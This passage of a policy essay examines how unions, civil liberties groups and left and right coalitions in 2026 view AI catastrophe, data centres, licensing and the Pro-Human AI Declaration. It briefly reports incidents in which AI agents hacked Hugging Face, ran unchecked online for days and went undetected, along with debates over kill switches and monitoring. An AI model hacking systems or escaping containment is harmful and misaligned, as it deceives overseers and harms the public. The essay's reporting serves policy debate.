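The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers among many others, backed two California bills to require a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and the other in 2024. The union also works with Republicans, including Josh Hawley, who introduced a Teamsters-backed bill in 2025 to speed up first union contracts. Like the actors and writers, the Teamsters have little need to discuss extinction, since their case is about the safety and jobs of people on the road today.

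### The fight over data centres

The sharpest dispute among unions is over a bill by Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would stop the construction of AI data centres until national safeguards are in place. The nurses' and professors' unions have endorsed it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), of the labour leaders who appeared with Sanders in April 2026, only those of the nurses and the flight attendants explicitly supported a slowdown, and the flight attendants' union hadn't formally endorsed the bill. Weingarten also appeared, but said the AFT was deferring to the AFL-CIO. When Mueller, a Semafor reporter, suggested to the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, that she wouldn't support a moratorium, Shuler answered "No."

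North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 construction unions, represents more than three million workers. Data centres account for only 2.3% of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law, but some local unions depend heavily on them. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports a union official's estimate that they provide at least 40% of members' working hours around Columbus, Ohio. For a local electricians' union in the Washington area, the figure is at least 50%. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200.

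Construction work outside data centres is getting scarcer. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centres, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Suppose a union local has 10,000 members and data centres provide half of their hours. If a moratorium ended that work and nothing replaced it, there would be full-time work for only 5,000 of them. Members would lose jobs they have now in exchange for protection against losses that may come later and fall on people in other unions.

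This is a conflict over policy, and AI safety groups couldn't resolve it by improving their image. An electrician could believe the warnings about extinction and still object to bearing so much of the burden of preventing it.

The building trades have become political allies of the technology companies. NABTU announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026, and in public its members talk about jobs and repeat the companies' argument that America is in a race with China. In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which has about 900,000 members, urged them to lobby Congress against bans on construction.

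Mark McManus, president of the plumbers and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built." That is plausible. The union's own survey found that it has members on over 90% of data centre projects, but a contractors' association estimates that only about a third of the labour is union, so contractors could find other workers for at least some of the jobs.

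His argument doesn't justify the lobbying, though. Union opposition helped defeat bills to regulate data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. If that opposition influences legislators, unions could make a moratorium more likely by staying neutral, without turning down any work.

White-collar unions have an obvious reason to be less tolerant of data centres. After an official of the Washington electricians defended data centres in a newspaper article, the president of the office workers' union replied that labour should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. Public opposition to local data centres also rose from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to surveys cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

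Unions can agree on labour standards more easily than on a ban. Resolution 7 calls for data centres that use union labour, conserve water and pay their share of energy costs. In January, NABTU (2026) thanked Senator Chris Van Hollen for a bill that combines data centre development with protections for construction workers. Van Hollen has also said that the most advanced models endanger all of humanity, so a politician can hold that view and keep the building trades' goodwill. But better wages and lower water use would not stop the AI in a data centre from escaping control.

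Weingarten's proposal avoids part of this conflict because it would pause dangerous AI systems but not data centre construction. This lets the AFT take the risk of extinction seriously without openly opposing the building trades. A long pause might still bring the unions into conflict, because companies that couldn't train larger models would probably order fewer data centres.

### What unions and AI safety groups can do together

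Unions and AI safety groups find it easiest to unite against a common opponent. In spring 2026, more than 40 organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to protect workers from AI and leave states free to pass stricter laws. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the AFT and WGA West among the signatories, along with the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The letter covers discrimination, surveillance and jobs, but does not mention extinction. The safety groups that signed were supporting labour's priorities, and they gained allies against federal preemption of state AI laws.

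They can also cooperate on limits to deployment. A nurse who doesn't trust a hospital's AI and a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous would both benefit from mandatory testing before release. Unions and AI safety groups also share an interest in protecting whistleblowers. The AFL-CIO's convention called for stronger protection as part of its workplace safety programme, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. AI safety groups want staff at AI companies to be able to report dangers without losing their jobs.

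Unions might also be better messengers to workers than AI executives. Mueller mentions an AFL-CIO poll in which workers trusted unions more than anyone else to protect them from AI's negative effects. The federation had an interest in that result, and workers who trust a union to defend their jobs may not trust it on extinction. But a union could at least introduce the subject to people who would ignore an AI executive.

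Unions and AI safety groups want different things when a law has to specify which AI is dangerous. A call-centre system that replaces 10,000 workers and can't do much else would pass an audit for catastrophic risk, but a union would want to bargain over it. If a company trained a superintelligence and kept it inside its own laboratory, workplace rules wouldn't apply because no employer would have bought it, yet AI safety groups would consider it far more dangerous than the call-centre system.

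GAAIA, a bill in Congress, has a similar imbalance between catastrophe and jobs. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praises its regular outside audits, which would assess whether developers' precautions against catastrophe are adequate. On jobs, the article describes the bill's efforts to understand AI's effect on the labour market. Unions may find that frustrating. The head of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO criticised an order by Newsom for offering "just more research", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

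British unions have objected more directly to the focus on catastrophe. In October 2023, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, helped organise an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak before his AI Safety Summit. More than 100 organisations called the summit a missed opportunity. They objected both to its focus on speculative existential risks and to its exclusion of the workers and communities AI was already affecting.

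In 2024 the TUC published a draft law on AI at work. It would make employers consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them, and give workers the right to have a person review those decisions. IPPR, a British think tank, also wants new bargaining rights and company board seats for workers. These measures wouldn't directly limit how powerful AI can become, although worker directors at an AI company could vote to slow development.

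### Is catastrophe a story that helps the bosses?

Many socialists think warnings of catastrophe mainly benefit AI companies, partly because they share the doubts about the technology that Emily Bender raised in "Stochastic Parrots" and repeats, with the sociologist Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025). The British socialist Richard Seymour dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as a long-running "PR game".

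A second argument is that talk of AI replacing workers harms them whether or not the technology works. The LPE Project, which publishes left-wing analysis of law and economics, argues that employers use the threat of replacement to make people accept lower pay and harder work. It sees a financial bubble as the real danger to jobs. If it is right, warnings about mass unemployment can also weaken workers. This is a problem for unions and Sanders at least as much as for AI safety groups, because a worker who expects to be replaced has more reason to accept a bad contract than one who has heard warnings about extinction.

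Fong (2026) argues that labour faces an existential crisis, but that AI didn't cause it. Membership figures support this view of the past. Only 5.9% of private-sector workers outside construction belonged to unions in 2025, after decades of decline that began long before chatbots. AI could still be a new threat to unions, however, and their existing weakness would leave them less able to resist it.

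Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, answers the sceptics from within the left. He accepts that they have reasons for suspicion, including the failed promises of cryptocurrency and earlier predictions of doom that came to nothing. But he points out that a real wolf does come in the story of the boy who cried wolf. He cites an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta admitted. He also notes that many of the people giving warnings, including academics, whistleblowers and the governor of the Bank of England, have no stake in selling AI.

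This evidence shows more clearly that AI is dangerous than that it could kill everyone. The governor warned about the banking system. The left-wing editor Nathan Robinson asked how AI would cause extinction, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a virus. The hacking incident doesn't show in detail how extinction would happen, but it weakens the assumption that an AI would have to do all the physical work itself, since a system that can break into computers might also steal money and pay people to work for it.

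Phillips's essay appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin, whose summary calls for labour power and state regulation to form a "pincer movement" against AI's dangers, without treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" or construction workers as class traitors. Unions can stop work, which most campaigners can't. Jacobin's article on data centres suggests that construction unions could use their position to make demands about safety and jobs. The Trotskyist paper Workers Vanguard also calls for labour to lead, in *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026).

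A strike by one construction trade might delay a data centre. But without enough support from other workers, contractors could replace the strikers, and the strike would probably be a weak way to control what a company trains there. Construction unions would also have to want safety limits enough to risk losing work, and so far they have mostly used their influence to keep construction going.

### Sanders on jobs and extinction

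Sanders presents job losses and extinction as parts of one problem. In a February 2026 Senate speech, he warned of mass unemployment, deeper inequality and existential risk, and said nearly 100 million jobs were in danger (Gairola 2026, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*). That would be about six in ten American jobs. The number is very uncertain because it comes from a 2025 report for which his staff asked ChatGPT to estimate how many jobs AI could replace.

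His data centre bill has the same combination. National Nurses United (2026), which supports the bill, explains in a fact sheet that the moratorium would last until safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared the economic gains, and that data centres didn't raise electricity prices or damage communities. The union lists "the future of humanity" among the things to protect. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter and the later call to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed to put that prohibition into law.

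In Sanders's account, the two dangers are linked because a few billionaires have the power to decide both how many workers to replace and how much risk everyone else must take. The dangers are also linked technically, because an AI that can do nearly any job would be harder for people to control than one that can only answer phones. Slowing development would give society more time to deal with both.

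Sanders has also proposed transferring 50% of the big AI companies' stock to a public fund, as Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes. The fund's dividends could support people who lose their jobs, but they wouldn't make a superintelligence any safer. They could also make a government reluctant to slow the companies down, because it would lose income. If the shares came with votes, though, the public could use those votes to demand caution.

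The article objects that AI shifts income and power from workers to investors, so socialists should build a movement against it. Shuler is also sceptical of government stakes, but for a different reason. She told Mueller that the stakes hadn't been part of the AFL-CIO's vision and that the federation preferred its own plan to put workers in charge of how AI is used.

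## Where do civil liberties groups stand on AI catastrophe?

Most American civil liberties groups don't discuss extinction when they write about AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has explicitly rejected catastrophe as a reason to regulate. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, takes the danger seriously but distrusts the executives who warn about it. A real conflict over policy seems to be the main reason civil liberties groups keep their distance from AI safety groups. Several measures meant to prevent catastrophe would give governments powers that civil liberties groups have long opposed, regardless of who asked for them.

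### What the groups have said

In July 2023 EFF told Congress that it "does not support the notion that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe". Its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends regulating particular uses of AI, such as automated decisions about jobs, housing and criminal justice, rather than the technology itself.

After the incidents of summer 2026, EFF began to ask for more. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) argued that ordinary precautions such as stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident. It said any new law should stop AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security, but should address demonstrated risks rather than doomsday scenarios. In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) added that developers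 had failed to detect most such incidents until long afterwards.

EFF blames careless companies for events that many AI safety researchers see as early signs of losing control of AI. Both views can be right, since a company can be careless with a system that is also getting harder to contain. Either explanation is a reason to make companies monitor their tests.

In September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a pause, Fight for the Future responded with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, called the executives "self-interested billionaires" but accepted that their technology was dangerous. She asked for strict regulation to hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm.

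The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) has been more sceptical. In comments to the US government, CDT (2024) warned that broadly regulating openly published models on the basis of "speculative risks" could undermine democratic values. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has concentrated on what governments do with AI. In March 2026, one of its lawyers warned of "immense dangers to our democracy" from AI-powered surveillance.

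The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has also focused on present harms and doesn't seem to have taken a public position on extinction. Its 2023 report *Generating Harms* covers harms such as scams, harassment and discrimination. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's former leader, later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside several AI safety groups.

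AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group in Berlin, takes long-term AI risks seriously but dislikes the usual way of describing them. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that superintelligence gets too much attention when highly capable models already need urgent regulation.

### Licences to train large models

Like Deborah Raji, EFF expects that licensing large models would leave AI development to the biggest companies. It also objects to giving officials the power to refuse a licence. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee on EFF's behalf that companies should be free to release models without asking the government's permission.

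This objection is much older than the dispute over AI. In the 1990s EFF backed Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish encryption software, and a federal court held that his source code was speech. Civil libertarians see a licence to publish software as a prior restraint, which stops people from speaking before anyone has shown that their speech does harm.

American courts have allowed some prior restraints under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. An AI licensing law could easily include deadlines and court review, but the burden of proof is harder to settle. Suppose tests can't establish whether a new model would help someone make a pandemic virus. The company may release the model if the government must prove danger, but not if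 the company must prove safety. Many AI safety researchers want companies to have to prove safety because proof of danger could come too late, and a better-drafted law wouldn't remove the disagreement over who bears the burden.

Licensing might also become harder to enforce over time. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* points out that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. Licensing could still allow time to prepare defences. But to keep dangerous models under control for longer, officials would have to supervise more and more people, which would increasingly restrict liberty.

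### Monitoring chips and users

To enforce limits on AI training, officials would have to find the computers involved. They might require chipmakers to record their buyers and cloud companies to report customers who train very large models. In 2023 EFF called blanket limits on computing power nearly impossible to enforce. Reporting could also compromise customers' privacy, because a cloud company may have to look closely at their work to know what to report.

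The strongest reply is that monitoring could exclude almost everyone. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would need nearly 8,000 years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company could reach it in three months with about 32,000 of these chips, far more than anyone has at home.

Even large developers might not have to reveal much. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in data centres store occasional digital fingerprints of the model they are training. Inspectors could use these to check whether a developer had described its training truthfully, while the model and its data stayed confidential. This would answer much of the privacy objection as long as the threshold stayed high. But cheaper training would create pressure to lower it, and a future government could use the same records for other purposes.

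Identity checks on users would affect far more people. An AI company might ask for identification before helping anyone with hacking or virology, in case the person is planning an attack. But people ask chatbots about illnesses, crimes and political views they wouldn't discuss with anyone they know, and a conversation with a name attached is useful to the police. A company could limit the damage by checking only people who want restricted help, so that a virologist could show a laboratory credential while everyone else stayed anonymous.

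### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, modify it and remove its safeguards. EFF argues that open publication spreads knowledge beyond the big companies and makes models easier to audit, and that open-source AI has "no inherent danger".

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if the law keeps the best models closed, only organisations rich enough to train them or ruthless enough to steal them will have them, and those organisations could become more powerful than any state. Many AI safety researchers also fear that a small group could use AI to seize power, but they would restrict the most capable systems to prevent this, whereas EFF would make those systems more widely available.

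On the other side, Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, opposes exempting open models and would make developers liable for foreseeable misuse. The best argument for special caution is that publication is irreversible. If a company discovers that terrorists are using a model on its own servers, it can cut them off, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A law could still allow most models to be open and require outside tests only before the release of the most capable ones.

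Guariglia recommends instead strengthening the systems that attackers would target. He wants government agencies to install security updates promptly, disclose software flaws instead of hoarding them for espionage, and use programming languages that prevent memory errors, which cause at least 65% of vulnerabilities. This is good advice against hacking, the subject of the hearing, but it works less well against biological weapons because the human immune system can't be patched like software.

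### Age checks

Civil liberties groups disagree with some of the AI safety movement's allies about online age checks, which would do little to prevent extinction. Gage lists Encode, which sponsored both of California's AI safety bills, among the groups that want laws requiring websites to check users' ages. EFF, CDT and Fight for the Future oppose such laws because they make companies check adults too, often with an identity document or a face scan.

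The best reply is a digital pass that proves only that its holder is over, say, 16. A bank or government office that already knows a person's age could issue it. With suitable cryptography, the website would learn nothing else, and the issuer wouldn't learn which websites the person visited. That would solve most of the surveillance problem, but it wouldn't help adults who have no identity documents. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the government shouldn't decide what a 15-year-old may read.

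### Where their interests meet

Civil liberties and AI safety groups can both support rules that force powerful organisations to disclose what they are doing. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, presents SB 53's transparency and whistleblower provisions as measures that both people who fear extinction and people who doubt that risk could accept. The ACLU represented Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, so protecting an engineer who exposes a dangerous AI test would resemble work it has already done.

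The groups also share a dislike of concentrated power. EFF wants to stop today's AI giants from blocking future competitors, and it has opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, which it sees as a favour to "a few, deep-pocketed companies".

Surveillance is the most promising subject for cooperation, because AI removes a practical limit on spying. Guariglia explains that following one person used to take many hours of work. A language model could now infer that someone attends a particular mosque by combining website visits, social media posts and phone location. EFF, the ACLU and CDT all support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 to 199, but it didn't become law. An AI safety group that fears a government using AI to keep itself in power permanently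 has good reason to support the bill too.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the ACLU, CDT and EFF sided with Anthropic against the Defense Department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its main dates from a court opinion, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

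On 3 March Hegseth designated Claude a supply chain risk, which barred the department's staff and contractors from using it in department work. Anthropic sued on 9 March, claiming the government was punishing the company for its views.

ACLU and CDT lawyers told the appeals court in Washington that Anthropic's campaign for limits on AI surveillance was protected speech. EFF filed a brief in California with the libertarian Cato Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's supporters also include Microsoft, nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI, former military leaders, Catholic theologians and a union of federal employees.

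Four other rights groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, supported neither party and saw Anthropic as a military contractor arguing over its terms. They accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of jointly committing war crimes in Iran, and said that military AI posed "catastrophic and irreversible human rights risks" even when it wasn't fully autonomous.

Courts have disagreed over whether the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was lawful. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the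 contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

EFF supported Anthropic's right to refuse but did not trust the company. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) criticizes Congress for leaving Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies" and calls for legislation. AI safety groups have a similar reason not to rely on a company's promises, because the company can drop them when they become expensive.

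### Elite image or emergency powers?

The dispute also shows why civil liberties groups might fear emergency powers over AI. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, members of Congress prepared a bill to let the government order the shutdown of dangerous models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, argues for a kill switch on the grounds that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days and did things that would be felonies if a person did them.

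A government that could shut down a model within minutes might contain a real emergency, but it could also use that power to threaten a company that had criticised it. Lin found that officials had already used a security power to make "a public example" of Anthropic. A law could reduce the danger by defining an emergency narrowly and making each order expire within days unless a judge extended it. Some risk of abuse would remain, because the judge would have little time to examine technical evidence that the government might want to keep secret.

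Civil liberties groups' behaviour suggests that they care more about such powers than about the elite image. They oppose age checks even when the sponsors are parents' and children's groups, which are not part of the technology elite. CDT joined Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, in signing a letter against age checks, so it will work with unlikely partners when it agrees with them. Civil liberties groups also got involved in Anthropic's case, so association with wealthy AI executives is not enough to keep them away.

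This evidence has limits. Civil liberties lawyers often defend the rights of people they dislike, so a court brief doesn't show that they would join a campaign. EFF also has a reputation to protect, since more than 30,000 members provide most of its money and corporate sponsors provide less than 5%. The elite image could also have an indirect effect, because someone who thinks of AI catastrophe as a billionaire's fantasy may never examine the evidence for it, and would then see no reason to accept even a small loss of liberty to prevent it.

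The best test of whether image or power divides civil liberties groups from AI safety groups would be a proposal that threatens no civil liberty. One example is mandatory monitoring of dangerous AI experiments inside companies, with no licences and no data about users. EFF already wants something similar. If civil liberties groups supported the measure on their own but refused to sign a joint letter with AI safety groups, the obstacle would probably be image. If they signed the letter but opposed the AI safety groups' proposals for licences and emergency shutdowns, the conflict would be about power.

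## How did left and right come to act together on AI?

Left and right first acted together on AI to stop a federal plan to override state AI laws. This was possible because conservatives had already split over the technology. Some of the same people have since called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but they haven't agreed on a federal law that would impose one.

### Conservatives against conservatives

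The tech right thinks warnings of catastrophe are a pretext for control. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that Trump's allies in venture capital see them as a ploy by the biggest AI companies to get rules that suit them. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's "AI czar", says executives who want the whole industry to slow down should slow down themselves. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has made the same argument.

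Sacks's challenge is not a good test of sincerity, because one company could do little to reduce the danger by stopping. If one of four leading companies stopped for a year, the other three would carry on, and the cautious company would lose customers for little gain in safety. A sincere executive would therefore ask for a law that binds every company, but an executive who wanted to hold back rivals would ask for the same law.

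Trump has publicly sided with Sacks. In September 2026 he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The same month he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Populist conservatives distrust the same executives as Sacks's camp does, but accuse them of hiding AI's dangers rather than exaggerating them. Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term who now hosts the show War Room, said the "Oligarchs" had "lied from the beginning about the dangers of acceleration", as Curi (2026) reports in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*. In the Senate, Josh Hawley is investigating AI's "existential risk".

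Religious and family groups object to AI for reasons that don't depend on the risk of extinction. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, told an audience in September that "God gave us dominion over this planet." Toscano would object to an AI companion that took the place of a friend or a parent, even if it always obeyed its makers and so passed a safety researcher's test of control.

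Outside Washington, the opposition is even broader. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes a movement of parents, religious leaders, environmentalists and former Tea Party activists. Their reasons vary, but they all believe the very rich will take the profits from AI while the middle and working classes bear the costs. Many also think Trump is protecting Silicon Valley.

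Some Republicans belong to neither camp. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said that a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Executives' warnings evidently persuade some Republicans, though they did not sway the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks.

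### The vote to save state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. They used budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority, so Democrats couldn't block it on their own.

Gage lists opponents of preemption on both the left (Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders) and the right (Bannon, Hawley, Rand Paul and Marjorie Taylor Greene). Greene had voted for the House bill, then said she hadn't known the ban was in it. More than 290 state lawmakers also opposed preemption.

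Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had a local reason to care, because her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. She briefly accepted a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. She then withdrew her support and sponsored an amendment to remove the ban altogether, with Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

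That total exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Most of the state laws at stake dealt with matters such as deepfakes and children's safety, not catastrophe. But the ban would also have prevented or discouraged California from enforcing SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law that Governor Newsom signed three months later.

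The tech right tried again that autumn, this time by seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. That exemption was shrewd, because many populist conservatives care most about child safety.

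### From a vote to a common demand

The next joint action, unlike the opposition to preemption, required a common view of what AI might become. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Bannon as a signatory alongside Prince Harry and Hinton. Other early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

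The statement changed no law, but organisers put its demand into a longer declaration the following March, and Sanders later wrote a stricter version into a bill.

### The Pro-Human Declaration

In January 2026 about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing beforehand who else was coming. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had invited participants. (Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the agenda in Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) gives 26–28 January.)

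The institute invited nobody from the AI industry, which its official Emilia Javorsky called "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed that companies' views dominated any meeting they attended. Nine years earlier, the institute had drawn up its Asilomar principles for AI with the industry's help, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed them. Leaving the industry out in 2026 directly addressed the suspicion that AI safety is a project of technology executives, but only partly, since the institute still chose the guests and wrote the preamble.

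The participants ratified a text that organisers had prepared in earlier workshops. 94% of those present supported even its least popular position, which suggests that the drafters had already removed whatever would divide the participants.

The institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists supporters of the declaration including the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. In all, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed.

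Signing the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* commits an organisation to fairly little. In a printed version, the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of its principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute used the same phrase in its own statement, where it also demanded collective bargaining and copyright protection and objected to treating AI's adoption as inevitable. The organisers at first listed the whole AFL-CIO as a signatory and had to correct this because only the Tech Institute had signed.

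The text is broad enough that Mustafa Suleyman signed it. He co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, and in November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He can support a ban on unsafe superintelligence, presumably because he expects Microsoft's to be safe.

Within a week of the launch, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. Their joint project is a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute had gained a powerful conservative partner, but the partnership was about child safety.

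### What the signatories asked for

The declaration has 33 principles under five headings. The table sorts the main ones by whether they concern catastrophe.

| Heading | Demands that concern catastrophe | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; off-switches; no systems designed to be able to copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; outside review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control | Honest claims about what AI can do |
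| Avoiding concentration of power | No irreversible limits on humanity's future | No monopolies or bailouts; shared prosperity; democratic consent to major changes in work |
| Protecting the human experience | None | Protection of families and children; tests of chatbots for suicide risk; labels on AI content; no addictive design |
| Human agency and liberty | None | No legal personhood for AI; free speech and religious practice; control over personal data |
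| Responsibility and accountability | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm; independent safety standards | Liability for defects; no undue influence by companies over their own rules |

Four of the 33 principles directly address catastrophe, all of them under the first heading. About five more relate to it, including two general statements that people must stay in control. The rest, roughly three-quarters of the principles, deal with other subjects.

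The four demands are strong, though. A regulator with the power they describe could forbid a company to start building a system, a power SB 53 does not grant. A church that signed to protect families has also endorsed that power, at least in spirit, and an AI safety group that signed for the off-switches has endorsed rules on chatbot addiction. Each gains allies for its main cause in exchange for supporting causes it may care about less.

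A small change of wording made the declaration's demand on superintelligence easier to meet than the October statement's. The statement required consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, while the declaration requires consensus that it "can be." Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

### What they left out

The words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear in the principles or the preamble. The preamble warns of risks to stability, security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy and democracy, and of a "race to replace" people at work and at home. People who think human extinction is science fiction can sign without embarrassment, and so can people who think it is likely, because a ban on uncontrollable AI would address that danger even though the text doesn't name it.

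The drafters also don't mention China or say whether states or the federal government should make the rules. They call for shared prosperity without mentioning taxes or public ownership. They leave out data centres, which would have set the building trades against environmentalists, and racial or other discrimination, the central concern of many AI ethics groups.

The participants' private discussions went further than the published text in at least one respect. Joe Allen of Humans First, a conservative-led campaign, told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the text covers only weapons of mass destruction. The organisers kept the attendance list and most of the discussion secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group dropped such points to avoid a quarrel or to keep the text short.

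The declaration's preamble may unite people who would otherwise avoid each other, because it condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Toscano objects to that ambition because he thinks it degrades the human person and the family, while Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres object because they see eugenics behind it. Effective altruists who think AI systems might one day deserve moral consideration would be less comfortable with the declaration, because it rules out designing AI that deserves personhood.

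The organisations that Hardin named at the launch leave out several kinds of group:

- AI ethics research groups, although Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, signed as an individual
- Large civil liberties groups such as the ACLU and EFF
- Civil rights and immigrants' rights organisations
- Environmental organisations
- Construction unions
- AI companies and their trade associations

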